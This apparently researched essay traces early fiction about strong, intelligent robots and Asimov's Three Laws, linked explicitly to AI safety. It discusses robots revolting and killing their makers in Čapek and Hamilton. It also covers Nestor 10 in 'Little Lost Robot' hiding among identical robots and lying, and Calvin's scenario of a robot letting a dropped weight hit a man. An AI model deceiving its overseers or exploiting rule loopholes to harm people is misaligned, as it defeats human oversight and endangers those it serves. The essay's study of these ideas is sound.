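# Early science-fiction warnings about strong, intelligent robots injuring people, and what they anticipated

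## What is a robot in these stories, and why were readers already afraid of one?

Between the 1920s and the 1950s, science-fiction writers in Europe and the United States imagined robots about as clever as people and far stronger, and explored how they might injure someone. The best known of these writers, the American Isaac Asimov, began publishing robot stories in 1940 and soon gave his robots the Three Laws of Robotics, built-in rules that put the safety of people first. By then readers had known stories about dangerous artificial beings for decades, and Asimov wrote partly in reply to those stories.

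In these stories, a robot is an artificial worker that can move, act and understand orders. The word comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning compulsory labour. Karel Čapek introduced it in his play *R.U.R.* at the suggestion of his brother Josef. His robots are made of artificial flesh, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* notes that "android" would now be more accurate. Other writers soon used "robot" for metal servants, and in science fiction it came mostly to mean a mobile machine with a roughly human shape.

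Researchers now study the real counterpart of this worry in the field of artificial intelligence (AI) safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm by accident, through misuse or by pursuing the wrong goals. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Most robots in the early stories fall well short of that, though Edmond Hamilton imagined something close to it in 1926.

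### Strength and intelligence in one machine

Early in the 1923 English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the general manager of a robot factory shows a visitor two of his cheapest labourers. He tells her that they are "as powerful as a small tractor" and that the company guarantees them "average intelligence". He presents their strength and intelligence as selling points, but these qualities also make the robots dangerous.

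A robot that is only strong is dangerous in the same way as any other powerful machine. A tractor or a stamping press can kill only someone who is in its way, so a fence or a locked door removes most of the risk. Walter Kateley's "Room for the Super Race" (1932) has robots of roughly this kind. According to the summary in Dark Worlds Quarterly's *Sloane's Second-Hand Robots*, an advanced people own about a million robot soldiers, each "a dozen times as strong as a man". An operator picks their actions from a keyboard of a thousand buttons. The robots can go only where the light of a control tower reaches them, so they can't reach anyone who stays out of it.

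Intelligence removes that protection, because the machine can choose where to use its strength. It can look for the gate, wait until the guard has left, or attack whatever keeps the fence working. In the third act of Čapek's play, the factory's managers, under siege in a house, electrify the garden railing, which their engineer can charge to 1,200 volts. Some robots grab hold, five of them die, and the rest retreat. The only human the railing kills is the company's business manager, who touches it by mistake after running out to offer the robots half a billion in banknotes. Later the robots capture the electrical works, the lamp in the room goes out, and the attackers are soon inside.

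### The fear before Asimov

People feared robots before the word "robot" existed. For nearly eighty years, audiences in Europe and later America watched the Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton built by the inventor von Kempelen. Library of America's *From Ambrose Bierce* (2018) explains that the Turk was a hoax, with a full-grown chess master hidden inside the cabinet working the figure's arm. Edgar Allan Poe, who saw the Turk in Virginia in 1835, suspected a hidden person partly because it sometimes lost, and he argued that a pure machine would always win.

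The chess-playing machine in Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", which Library of America's *Ambrose Bierce (1842–1914?)* dates to 1899, has no hidden player, and it loses. In the Standard Ebooks text, an inventor named Moxon tells the narrator that he believes a machine thinks about the work it is doing. A thumping noise from the workshop interrupts him. He goes to check and returns with four bloody scratches on his cheek, explaining that a machine in there "lost its temper and cut up rough". Later that night the narrator walks in on Moxon playing chess against a squat figure built like a gorilla. Moxon calls checkmate and steps quickly behind his chair. The figure lunges across the table and strangles him, with a look of calm thought on its painted face.

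Bierce offers two explanations for the automaton's attack and does not choose between them. Beforehand it shrugs and bangs the table like a bad loser, which suggests anger. Then it whirs like a mechanism that has escaped "the repressive and regulating action of some controlling part", which suggests a malfunction. The difference matters for preventing another death, because replacing a faulty part would not fix a machine that resents losing. The killing itself is also in doubt, since the house burns down and the narrator admits years later that he is less sure of what he saw. In the 1980s and 1990s several scholars argued that there was no robot and that a jealous mistress or Moxon's assistant was the killer, but according to Library of America, this reading has won few followers.

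Čapek extended the danger from one workshop to the whole world. According to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he wrote the play in 1920, and it opened in Prague early in 1921 and reached New York the next year. In the play, an island factory sells robots by the shipload as the cheapest possible workers. They want nothing and feel almost no pain. Now and then a robot has a fit, throws down what it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers regard this as a defect, and their strict rule is to send the robot to the stamping mill.

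Helena Glory, who came to the island to liberate the robots and stayed to marry the general manager, thinks the fits are a sign of a soul. She persuades Dr Gall, the head of research, to make the robots more like people, hoping they will then understand people and not hate them. Gall secretly alters a few hundred, chiefly in their "irritability". Radius, a robot with an unusually good brain, has a fit, smashes some statues and tells Helena that he wants to be "master over people". Under the rule he should go to the mill. Gall warns Helena that sparing him is dangerous, but she spares him anyway, and Radius leads the attack on the house.

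The characters argue over what caused the revolt while they wait to die. Short summaries of the play tend to mention only Gall, the scientist who made the robots too human, but Čapek also makes a good case for other causes. Busman, the business manager, works out that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and concludes that Gall's experiment made no difference. He blames the number of robots. He says they were bound to become stronger than humanity sooner or later, and that the company sped this up because demand set its output. Governments contributed too. When American workmen smashed the robots that had taken their jobs, people gave the robots guns, and governments then turned them into soldiers. Helena reads in a newspaper that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians, evidently on their commander's orders.

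That massacre comes before the general revolt, and the robots who carry it out seem to be following orders. Gall's alteration may explain the leaders of the revolt, but not the rifles, the military training or the robots' thousand-to-one majority, all of which human customers had paid for. The universities petitioned for a limit on production, but the shareholders refused, and the governments wanted more robots for their armies.

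The robots' manifesto orders them to kill every human being, spare the factories and then go back to work. They leave one man alive, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. But he cannot help them make more robots, because Helena has burnt the only copies of the manufacturing formula and he cannot reconstruct it. Eight million robots wear out within a year. The play ends when Alquist finds two young robots who are each ready to die for the other, and sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

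*R.U.R.* has somewhat limited value as a forecast about machines, though audiences remembered its robots. Seton Hill University quotes Čapek's complaint to the critics that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reads the play as being about slavery, class, race and revolution. The robots are made in a factory but revolt as slaves, so an engineer can learn little from them about how a machine might fail.

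Hamilton's *The Metal Giants*, published in the magazine *Weird Tales* in 1926, has a real machine in it and shows more exactly how a harmless device becomes dangerous. Detmold, a professor of electro-chemistry, builds an artificial brain, and his university forces him out after he announces it. At this stage the brain is a black metal egg ten inches long. It gets its current from outside apparatus and can only close a shutter over its one lens when the light is too bright. When a friend asks what an intelligence might be like with nothing to direct it, "a brain without a soul", Detmold calls that mysticism and continues his work.

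Over the next three years Detmold removes the brain's limits one at a time, adding two better eyes, an ear, a pair of flexible metal arms, and finally an internal source of current, so that it no longer depends on anything outside itself. It learns to read but will read only science. Detmold writes it message after message and gets no reply. Then it completes an experiment that had defeated him and every other researcher, and he decides, in triumph, that he has made a mind greater than man's. Soon afterwards he falls ill and spends more than a month in hospital, leaving the brain alone with his tools.

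Detmold returns to find the brain gone. He finds it in a clearing in the hills, floating above the ground and directing machines it has built. It attacks him with a gas that dissolves the bones in two of his fingers, and he runs, the word "Frankenstein" repeating in his mind. According to *Robots Run Amok* (2015), the brain then builds walking giants about 300 feet high, which kill thousands of people with poison gas and by knocking down buildings. Detmold eventually defeats the brain but dies in the process.

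The science is nonsense, but the order of events is well thought out. The egg on the table could hurt nobody until it had arms, its own power and an absent owner, and Detmold supplied all of these before he knew what it wanted. Hamilton also has the brain give its giants some intelligence of their own, but it seemingly takes care to keep them too limited to revolt, avoiding Detmold's mistake.

By 1939 a writer could reverse the pattern. "Eando Binder" began as the joint pen name of two brothers, but Otto Binder alone wrote the series about the robot Adam Link, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Binder, Eando*. The first story, "I, Robot", which Adam narrates, came out in *Amazing Stories* in January 1939. Nicoll (2017), in *Like a Mirror Held Before Me*, describes him as 500 pounds of metal with a brain of iridium sponge. His maker, the kindly Dr Link, has trained him with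 care. When Dr Link dies in a household accident, people at once accuse the robot of killing him.

Adam is both strong and intelligent, the two traits that make a robot dangerous, but he has done nothing wrong. In Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), the roboticist Robin Murphy recounts how Adam comes across a copy of *Frankenstein* and finally understands why everyone treats him so badly. Blaming him for the man's death is unjust but understandable, because a very strong machine was alone with a man who is now dead, and nobody can tell what it is thinking.

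Harris (2018) notes that Asimov acknowledged that Binder's story had inspired his own. Asimov's first collection of robot stories, published in 1950, has the same title as Binder's story. Murphy and Harris both report that the publisher chose the title against Asimov's wishes, but according to the encyclopedia's entry on Binder, Asimov used it to acknowledge Binder.

### The Frankenstein complex

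Adam Link ran into what Asimov called the Frankenstein complex, the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers. The term first appeared in Asimov's 1947 story "Little Lost Robot". Aberystwyth University quotes him defining it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". The name comes from Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which a scientist brings an artificial man to life. It fits the films better than the book, where the creature turns violent only after his maker has run away from him and everyone else has rejected him.

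According to Asimov, the robot that destroys its maker was a stock plot by the time he started writing. He said that from 1939 his own stories "self-consciously combated" this Frankenstein complex and made robots the friends and servants of humanity. This is now the usual account of how robot fiction developed, but histories of the pulp magazines, the cheap fiction monthlies that published most American science fiction, support only part of it.

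*Radium-Age Robots* (Glenn, 2010) lists five stories between 1889 and 1899 in which a mechanical housemaid, nursemaid or dancing partner runs amok. It also describes "Sola" (1930), in which an inventor flies into a rage at his artificial woman and she crushes him to death. *Hugo's Robots*, from Dark Worlds Quarterly, retells John Scott Campbell's "The Infinite Brain" (1930), in which a man reaches for the switch of a thinking machine, and a metal arm shoots up from the floor and drags him away. The machine later sets out to conquer the world.

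But the same survey expected the magazines of Hugo Gernsback, who founded *Amazing Stories*, to be full of robots, and found only a few in the 1920s. Many of the robots that followed have no will of their own, and the danger is a person using a strong tool. In "The Robot Master" (1929), a madman sends robots to bomb New York from a control board. In "The Robot Terror" (1930), a criminal steers a killing machine by radio. In "The Man Who Laughs" (1930), an inventor holds his enemy at gunpoint and makes him press the buttons on a robot, which then kills him. Hamilton also wrote a story of this kind, "The Reign of the Robots" (1931), in which the robot tyrants of the future are a hoax staged by an anti-machine society to frighten a rich man into giving it twenty million dollars.

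Other robots were funny, loyal or sad. By 1907, L. Frank Baum's clockwork man Tiktok was serving Dorothy faithfully in the Oz books. J. Storer Clouston's *Button Brains* (1933) is a comic novel about a robot that people keep mistaking for the man it copies. In John Wyndham's "The Lost Machine" (1932), a stranded Martian robot wanders among people who fear it, then destroys itself to keep them from getting technology they are not ready for. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the early pulp robots "generally ambivalent" and says that sympathy soon prevailed. By the late 1930s the magazines were printing stories about a man who marries his ideal mechanical woman and about robots dying out on an empty Earth. The encyclopedia reports "little evidence" of a Frankenstein complex in the fiction around 1940, when Asimov's first robot story came out.

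So Asimov's complaint fits 1930 better than 1940. He was also less alone than he suggested. He owed a debt to Binder, and Glenn records that he also credited his feeling for benevolent robots to Neil R. Jones's Zoromes, living brains in metal bodies who first appeared in 1931. This evidence doesn't settle what the wider public felt. Far more people had seen Boris Karloff play the monster than had read *Amazing Stories*, and Murphy calls the question of whether people in general have a Frankenstein complex "a source of endless debate".

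Asimov did differ from most earlier writers in what he thought should follow from the fear. Bierce's inventor steps behind a chair, Čapek's managers electrify a railing, and Detmold has no precaution. In a passage that Aberystwyth University quotes, Asimov pointed out that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, and he asked readers to consider a robot "as simply another artifact". On that view, a machine with a person's intelligence and a tractor's strength needs a safety device like any other product, and someone has to design that device before the machine leaves the factory.

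## How did Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics deal with a machine stronger than its owner?

The robot in Asimov's first published robot story, *Robbie*, is a nursemaid, a job that leaves a very strong machine alone with a small child. The story appeared in *Super Science Stories* in September 1940 under the title "Strange Playfellow". John W. Campbell, editor of the rival magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, had rejected it as too similar to Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", another story about a lovable robot. Most people now read a revised version, which opens Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950).

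In the revised version Robbie, who cannot speak, has looked after eight-year-old Gloria Weston for two years. He plays hide-and-seek with her, gives her rides on his shoulders and likes to hear her tell Cinderella. His arms can bend a two-inch steel bar into a pretzel. Gloria's mother wants him gone, partly because the neighbours are talking and Gloria won't play with other children, but also because she is afraid of him. She says that nobody knows what he may be thinking and that one day "some little jigger will come loose" and he will "go berserk", but she can't bring herself to say what would happen next.

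Her husband George tells her that Robbie can't help being faithful and kind, because his makers built his whole mind to be that way. He adds that the First Law of Robotics makes it "a mathematical impossibility" for a robot to harm a human being. He says the robot would stop working altogether long before enough could go wrong to alter that Law. An engineer also overhauls Robbie twice a year, just in case.

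Weston's claim about breakdowns matters more than his praise of Robbie's character, because every machine breaks eventually. He claims that if Robbie's parts fail, they will fail in a safe order, so that Robbie stops moving before the First Law stops working. Railway air brakes follow the same principle, stopping a train when its brake line loses pressure. The one machine that malfunctions in the story fits this pattern. A talking robot in a museum burns out half a dozen coils when Gloria asks it about "a robot just like you", and can then only splutter. But that robot can't move, so it could hardly have hurt her anyway. Weston has no evidence of his own about Robbie, and he shivers as he reassures his wife.

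The 1940 magazine text of "Robbie" doesn't include the First Law. In that version, Weston relies only on Robbie's purpose to reassure his wife, saying, "He's a machine—made so." This doesn't answer her fear, since a loose part could damage a robot's kindness as easily as anything else. Asimov added the Law for the book, along with the bad feeling in the village, and replaced Robbie's tentacles with hands. Reading the original "Robbie" as the first story about the Three Laws therefore attributes a later idea to it.

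The Westons send Robbie away and buy a collie, but Gloria pines for Robbie. Her father arranges a tour of the robot factory and has Robbie placed where she will see him. The general manager boasts that the robot workshop has not had an accident in five years. Gloria spots Robbie, squeezes through the railing and runs into the path of a tractor. Her father vaults the railing too late, and the overseers, being "only human", cannot stop the tractor in time. Robbie reaches her half a second before the tractor does and snatches her up at full speed, knocking the breath out of her.

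Čapek's factory manager had advertised a robot as strong as a small tractor. In Asimov's story, a robot uses similar strength to save a child from a tractor after a railing and five human overseers fail to keep her safe. Her mother, Mrs Weston, then agrees to keep the robot, but the public remains opposed to robots. In the book's later history, most governments ban them from Earth between 2003 and 2007, except for research.

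### Who thought of the Laws?

Asimov dated the Three Laws to a conversation with Campbell on 23 December 1940, when he came to pitch a story about a robot that could read minds. The historian Andrew Liptak writes in Kirkus Reviews that Campbell described the rules such a robot would have to follow, and that the beginnings of those rules were already in Asimov's first two robot stories. In the critic Alexei Panshin's version of the conversation, quoted on the book site 1000Kitap, Campbell says that robots can't harm people, must obey orders "without doing harm", and must protect themselves "without doing harm or proving disobedient".

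If Panshin's wording is accurate, the Laws were ranked from the first conversation but did not yet include the inaction clause, which forbids a robot to let a person come to harm by doing nothing. Asimov said he included this part of the First Law because of "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough. Clough rewrites the commandment against killing for comfortable people, who need not strive "officiously to keep alive" anybody else, and Asimov did not want robots to have that excuse.

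Asimov credited Campbell with the Laws, while Campbell said that Asimov already had them in his head and only needed to state them. Their friend Randall Garrett later suggested that the two had made them together, and Asimov enthusiastically adopted that account. The stories fit it well. In the 1940 magazine version of his story, Robbie behaves much as the Laws would require, but nobody states a rule or ranks one above another.

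Other writers had similar ideas. In "Adam Link's Vengeance" (1940), Binder's robot thinks, "A robot must never kill a human, of his own free will." Black Gate's *The First Three Laws of Robotics* (2017) credits William P. McGivern, not Asimov, with printing the first set of three laws for a robot, in "Sidney, the Screwloose Robot" (June 1941). Sidney's laws are "You must be industrious, you must be efficient, you must be useful." These laws concern only output, so a robot could obey all three and still injure people.

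Asimov introduced his Laws gradually. He mentioned the First Law in "Liar!", the mind-reading story, which *Astounding* published in May 1941. All three appeared in "Runaround", which the same magazine published in March 1942.

### What the Laws require

In Asimov's *Runaround*, an engineer named Gregory Powell, sitting in the dark on Mercury, counts the Laws off on his gloved fingers:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
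2. It "must obey the orders given it by human beings", unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. It "must protect its own existence", unless doing so would break either of the other two Laws.

Each Law applies only when it doesn't conflict with a Law above it. If an owner orders a robot to hit a neighbour, the robot must refuse. If the owner orders it into a burning building, it must go, even if the fire will destroy it. If somebody attacks the robot with a hammer, it may dodge but may not hit back. If the attacker orders it to stand still while being hit, it must.

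Ranking obedience or self-protection above human safety would bring back a danger from the older stories. If obedience came first, a robot would kill on command, as Čapek's robot soldiers do. If self-protection came first, a robot would fight anyone who came to scrap it, and the managers in Čapek's play could never have sent one to the stamping mill. Asimov's ranking keeps a robot from using its strength to hurt people, whether to protect itself or to obey a malicious owner. The robot can still use that strength to carry loads and pull children out of the way of tractors.

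Without the First Law's inaction clause, Robbie could have watched the tractor run Gloria over and broken no Law. But the clause also takes some control away from the owner. It requires a robot to watch for harm, predict it and step in, and because this duty belongs to the First Law, the owner can't override it with an order. Asimov later wrote stories in which the clause is weakened or extended to cover all of humanity.

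### The robot as a tool

Asimov defended the Laws as ordinary product safety. He compared a robot with a knife that has a hilt, and argued that the makers of almost every tool already follow three similar rules. A tool must be safe to use. It must do its job, unless that would harm the user. It must stay intact, unless safety or the job requires its destruction, as when a fuse burns out to save a house. He called the Laws "obvious from the start" and took credit only for putting them into brief sentences.

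Asimov also answered people who took *Frankenstein* as a warning against knowledge itself. In a passage that Aberystwyth University quotes, he accepts that knowledge has its dangers but asks whether people should retreat from knowledge or use it as a barrier against those dangers. He saw the First Law as such a barrier. According to Googe's *I Ought to be Thy Adam* (2017), people in the stories accept robots among them only because they know that nobody can make one without the Laws.

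The tool argument is a good one, but it doesn't support the inaction clause, since nobody expects a well-made knife to stop somebody else's knife. That clause comes from Clough's poem, and so from an idea about what people owe one another. In a later story, "Evidence", a character defends the Laws on these grounds instead. She points out that decent people also avoid harming others, obey proper authority and look after themselves, so someone who kept all three Laws might be a robot or might simply be "a very good man".

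A hilt protects any hand that holds the knife, but the First Law protects people only if the robot can recognise a human being, foresee an injury and choose an action that prevents it. Čapek's robots got past an electric fence by capturing the power station. Asimov put the safeguard inside the robot's brain, so that the robot would have no wish to get past it. This is an improvement on a physical barrier, but it makes the safeguard depend on the judgement of the machine it is supposed to control.

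### The positronic brain

A positronic brain controls each of Asimov's robots. In *I, Robot*, Asimov describes it as a spongy globe of platinum and iridium about the size of a human brain, much like the iridium sponge inside Adam Link. It has replaced the "miles of relays and photocells" of older calculating machines. The name comes from the positron, a particle discovered in 1932, but Asimov doesn't explain what positrons do in the brain.

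Asimov says more about how people design the brain. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's "robopsychologist", learns to construct brains on paper, by calculation, so that she can accurately predict how each will respond to a given stimulus. Engineers build the Laws in at this stage, so a robot does not consult them as a list of rules and cannot decide to stop believing in them. Googe calls the Laws the foundation of every positronic brain in these stories.

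Asimov was not consistent about how fundamental the Laws are to a robot's design. In the early stories, they are safeguards that engineers choose to install and could, with some trouble, change. By the novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954), they are part of the mathematics underlying the whole robot brain, and a roboticist believes that redeveloping the theory from scratch would take a century. The difference matters for safety because a manufacturer in a hurry can leave out the Laws if they are optional, but not if nobody knows how to build a robot without them.

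### What goes wrong in "Runaround"

Powell and his partner Mike Donovan have been on Mercury for twelve hours, with one modern robot, nicknamed Speedy. The photocell banks that protect them from the sun are failing, and the men will slowly broil unless they get a kilogram of selenium to repair the banks. Donovan sends Speedy to fetch it from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy is still out. Donovan plots his position by radio and finds that he has circled the pool four times in two hours. The men can't fetch the selenium themselves, because their suits protect them from direct sunlight for only twenty minutes.

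Powell and Donovan go after Speedy on two robots left over from an expedition ten years earlier, which show how manufacturers had previously tried to make robots safe. These huge machines answer "Yes, Master" to everything and will not walk unless a person is sitting on their shoulders. Powell guesses that the makers were trying to calm a public that wanted robots banned. The safeguard was crude but easy to check, since anyone could see whether a robot had a rider. Speedy has no such restriction and is about fifteen times as fast.

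When Powell and Donovan find Speedy, he is staggering and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan, and he runs away when they call. Powell asks for the exact words of the order. Donovan had told Speedy that they needed some selenium, said where to find it, and told him to get it. The job seemed routine, so Donovan put no urgency into the order, and the Second Law was acting on Speedy only weakly. The Third Law was acting on him more strongly than usual because a robot of his model costs as much as a battleship, and the manufacturer had strengthened its self-protection to avoid losing one.

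The pool is dangerous to a robot because volcanic gas seeping out near it contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron at that temperature. As Speedy gets closer, the danger grows, and so does the force of the Third Law, until at a certain distance it exactly cancels the order. He keeps returning to that distance, because the Third Law drives him back if he goes closer and the order draws him in again if he moves away.

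A toy model makes the trap easier to see. Its numbers are an illustration and do not come from the story. Let *r* be Speedy's distance from the pool. The order pulls him inward with a constant strength of 4, however far away he is. The danger pushes him outward with a strength of 100/*r*², so that halving the distance makes the push four times as strong. He balances where the two are equal:

100/*r*² = 4, so *r*² = 25 and *r* = 5.

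At a distance of 4, the push is 6.25, which is stronger than the pull of 4, so he backs away. At a distance of 6, the push falls to about 2.8, which is weaker than the pull, so he comes forward. He ends up back at 5 in both cases. Changing the strength of the push or pull changes the size of the circle but does not get rid of it.

| Situation | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | Distance at which they balance |
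|---|---|---|---|
| Donovan's casual order | 4 | 100/*r*² | 5 |
| A weaker order | 1 | 100/*r*² | 10 |
| An urgent order | 25 | 100/*r*² | 2 |
| The casual order, with a stronger Third Law or more gas | 4 | 400/*r*² | 10 |

The model explains how far from the pool Speedy stays, but not why he runs around the circle instead of standing still on it. Powell blames the drunken behaviour on the balance itself, which has thrown half the paths in Speedy's brain "out of kilter".

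As Powell recites the Laws, an order outranks self-protection however close the danger, so Speedy should have walked into the gas and filled his bucket. In the robot's brain, however, each Law is a "potential", a push of a certain strength, and an order outranks self-protection only while its push is stronger. The manufacturer had strengthened the push for self-protection because Speedy was expensive, and Donovan had weakened the push to obey by giving his order casually. Neither action looked reckless, but together they kept the order from outranking self-protection.

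### How the First Law breaks the circle

Speedy is in no state to take new orders, so Donovan suggests driving him away from the pool by increasing the danger. Oxalic acid gives off carbon monoxide when heated, and there is plenty of it at the station. The men spend hours fetching it and have the old robots throw two jars of it behind Speedy. He bounds towards them, apparently free, but goes back to his circle when the gas drifts off. In the model, the acid raises the push from 100/*r*² to perhaps 400/*r*² for a few minutes, which moves the balance point from 5 to 10 and then back. Powell realises that seven tons of acid would have made no difference, because they were only moving the balance point.

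Powell's last option is the First Law, so he rides out into the sunlight, gets down about 300 yards from Speedy and walks until he is too far out to get back alive. The robot he rode reacts first. It apologises for moving without a rider and follows him, even after he orders it to stop. Powell doesn't want its help, because it is too slow to get him to the shade in time. He is stumbling away from it when Speedy, suddenly behaving normally again, grabs his arms and carries him to safety. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and Speedy returns in 42 minutes.

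The First Law works on two very different machines, one of which has to break its own safety rule to obey it. But by then Powell and Donovan had been in mortal danger for hours, and the Law hadn't protected them because Speedy didn't know they were in danger. Donovan had never told him what the selenium was for. If he had, the inaction clause would presumably have sent Speedy straight through the gas. The First Law acts only on harm that the robot can perceive, so Powell had to nearly kill himself in plain sight to trigger it.

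Speedy endangers people in a new way. Bierce's chess player strangles its maker and Hamilton's giants knock down buildings, but Speedy touches people only to rescue them. He nearly kills two men by failing to come back. This danger grows as robots become more useful, because the more work people hand over to a machine, the worse off they are when it stops.

### What counts as harm?

The First Law depends on the word "harm", which nobody defines. Robbie knocks the breath out of Gloria while saving her from a tractor, and most people would say that he didn't harm her, just as a surgeon cuts people open to help them. Hurt feelings evidently count as harm too, since in EBSCO's summary of "Liar!" the mind-reading robot is caught between obeying orders and "telling a truth that will hurt a human". The First Law could therefore make a robot lie, which might surprise a customer who thought of it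 as a limit on the robot's physical strength.

Asimov's characters often reply that the English sentences are only a summary, and that the Laws in a robot's brain are mathematics. Powell talks about potentials, and Weston about mathematical impossibility. On this view, the meaning of the word "harm" in the First Law doesn't affect what a robot does, just as the wording of a pressure cooker's label doesn't affect the pressure at which its safety valve opens.

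The reply answers one version of the objection, because a robot that never reads a sentence can't quibble about its wording. But just as someone had to choose the pressure at which the valve opens, whoever designs a positronic brain has to decide which events trigger the First Law and how strongly, and how to weigh a bruise against a crushed child or a certain small injury against a possible large one. The mathematics can give an exact answer in every case and still fail to reflect what people care about. Weston's "mathematical impossibility" would then prove only that Robbie never does anything his designers' equations define as harm.

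"Runaround" is evidence that Asimov's engineers cannot reliably catch such mistakes on paper, even though Calvin can predict how a brain will respond to a given stimulus. The company knew that it had strengthened Speedy's Third Law, and Powell, who says he is no robot specialist, explains why Speedy is circling within minutes of seeing how he behaves. Yet nobody had predicted the circling, because nobody had thought to calculate what would happen if a leak of volcanic gas coincided with an offhand order.

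## How could a robot bound by the Laws still injure or kill someone?

The First Law is intact in "Runaround", but in "Little Lost Robot" (*Astounding*, March 1947) the manufacturer has removed half of it to satisfy a customer, Hyper Base. This is a government station in the asteroid belt where physicists are developing an engine for interstellar travel. Its commander, Major-General Kallner, has lost a robot among those on a cargo ship, which should be carrying sixty-two and now holds sixty-three. They are all the same model, none shows any wear, and every one of them denies having worked at the base.

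Kallner sends for Susan Calvin and for Peter Bogert, the manufacturer's mathematical director. Calvin asks why any one of the sixty-three won't do. Bogert admits that the missing robot, Nestor 10, is one of a few the company built without the inaction clause.

### Why the company removed the clause

The physicists at Hyper Base sometimes had to step into a field of gamma radiation. A person could stay there for half an hour without harm, but a robot with the full First Law would run in to drag the person out. If the field was very weak, the rescue succeeded, and work stopped until somebody cleared the robots away. If the field was a little stronger, the radiation destroyed the robot's brain before the robot could reach anyone.

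When the staff tried arguing, the robots replied that a man might forget the time and stay for an hour. The staff told them they were destroying themselves over a remote chance, but this failed because self-protection is only the Third Law. Strict orders to stay out also failed, because obedience is only the Second. The robots were applying the ranking correctly, but the First Law sets no minimum risk, so a tiny chance of injury to a person outweighs any order and the certain loss of the robot.

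The company responded with a version of the First Law that only forbids robots to harm human beings. This stopped the rescues, but it was a much bigger change than the problem required. The makers of Speedy, the robot in "Runaround", had adjusted the strength of one of his Laws. Engineers could presumably have likewise made the inaction clause less sensitive to small risks, but nobody at Hyper Base mentions this possibility.

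The government had been telling opponents of robots that every robot had an unbreakable First Law, but it offered the company a fortune to alter that Law in some robots and threatened it with anti-robot legislation if it refused. The company agreed to make twelve altered robots for use only at Hyper Base, and the government would destroy them once the engine worked. To keep them secret, the company left serial numbers off every robot of the model, delivered altered and normal ones together, and ordered the altered ones never to reveal the change to outsiders. It also didn't tell Calvin, its chief psychologist.

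Nestor 10 can hide only because of these precautions, since a serial number would have identified him in minutes. They also weaken George Weston's assurance, in "Robbie", that a robot would break down completely before its First Law changed. That may be true of wear and loose parts, but it doesn't protect anyone from a manufacturer who builds the robot with a different First Law.

### Calvin's case for the First Law

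Calvin wants to destroy all sixty-three robots at once. Bogert objects that they cost thirty thousand dollars each, or nearly two million in all, and that the company has modified the First Law, not removed it. Calvin answers, "All normal life, Peter, consciously or otherwise, resents domination", and adds that the resentment is stronger when the master is inferior. She says a robot is physically superior to a human being and, to an extent, mentally superior as well, and that only the First Law makes it submit. Without that Law, she says, the first person to give a robot an order would be killed.

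Bogert tells Calvin she is showing a Frankenstein complex, and he has a point. She assumes a machine will react as living things do, and she doesn't explain why its makers would have built resentment into it. She also attributes a robot's obedience to the First Law, when it comes from the Second. The altered robots already at the base are, if anything, friendlier than normal. They annoy the physicists by staying calm, pointing out mistakes and showing off what they know, but a clever colleague can be just as irritating.

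Part of Calvin's argument holds even if robots feel no resentment. A robot is so strong and fast that a person can't stop it once it has a reason to hurt them, whatever that reason is. Only the First Law then protects them. In Nestor 10's case, a human may have given the robot a reason. Gerald Black, a young physicist who was tired and behind with his work, lost his temper when the robot pestered him to repeat an experiment. He told it, "Go lose yourself", along with abuse so strong that he can hardly bring himself to repeat it to Calvin.

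Donovan's order to Speedy was too casual, while Black's order to Nestor 10 was far too forceful. Bogert points out that Black had the most authority over the robot and spoke with the greatest possible urgency, so nobody can now cancel the order. He thinks Nestor 10 is hiding, and lying about it, out of obedience. Calvin believes Black's insults have also made the robot want to prove himself.

### The dropped weight

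Bogert challenges Calvin to name one way an altered robot could harm a human being. She imagines a robot holding a heavy weight above a man. Letting go is harmless if the robot knows it is quick and strong enough to snatch the weight back before it lands. But once the weight is falling, the robot can change its mind and let it hit him, because gravity is then doing the damage and the robot is only failing to stop it.

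Asimov gives no figures, but some simple ones show how much time the robot has. Suppose the weight starts 2 metres above the man's head. Ignoring air resistance, it falls for

*t* = √(2 × 2 / 9.81) ≈ 0.64 seconds.

If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to catch the weight, it can wait until about 0.44 seconds after letting go, when the weight has fallen just under a metre. A person takes about a quarter of a second to start reacting to something they see, so even if the man happens to be looking up, he has less than 0.4 seconds to get out of the way.

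| Time after release | Distance fallen | With the full First Law | Without the inaction clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The robot may let go, because it will have to catch the weight | The robot may let go, because it is able to catch the weight |
| 0.44 s | 0.94 m | Last chance: the robot must act now | Last chance: the robot may act or do nothing |
| 0.64 s | 2 m | The robot has already caught the weight | The weight hits the man, and the robot has broken no rule |

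Bogert rightly calls this "an awful stretch of imagination", but the reasoning is sound. A robot that can catch the weight can safely let it go only if something guarantees that it will catch it, and the missing clause was that guarantee. The two halves of the First Law look like separate duties, and the company assumed that it could delete one and keep the other intact. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Computer*, Clarke (1993) also concludes that removing the clause undermined the part that remained.

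The shortened Law still forbids a robot to drop a weight on someone if it knows when it lets go that it won't catch it, because the drop and the failure to catch can be treated as a single harmful act. The Law doesn't stop a robot that lets go intending to catch the weight and then changes its mind, which is the case Calvin was careful to describe.

A narrower inaction clause, requiring a robot to prevent any harm that its own actions have set in motion, would have closed the loophole. Many legal systems place this duty on people. The robots would then have had to catch any weights they dropped but could have left the physicists alone in the radiation. Even this clause would have needed care at Hyper Base, because Nestor 10 worked on the field generators and might well have switched on the field himself. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, Roger MacBride Allen's authorised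 sequels to Asimov, beginning in 1993, include a faction of robots that also lack the inaction clause.

### Sixty-three robots and one liar

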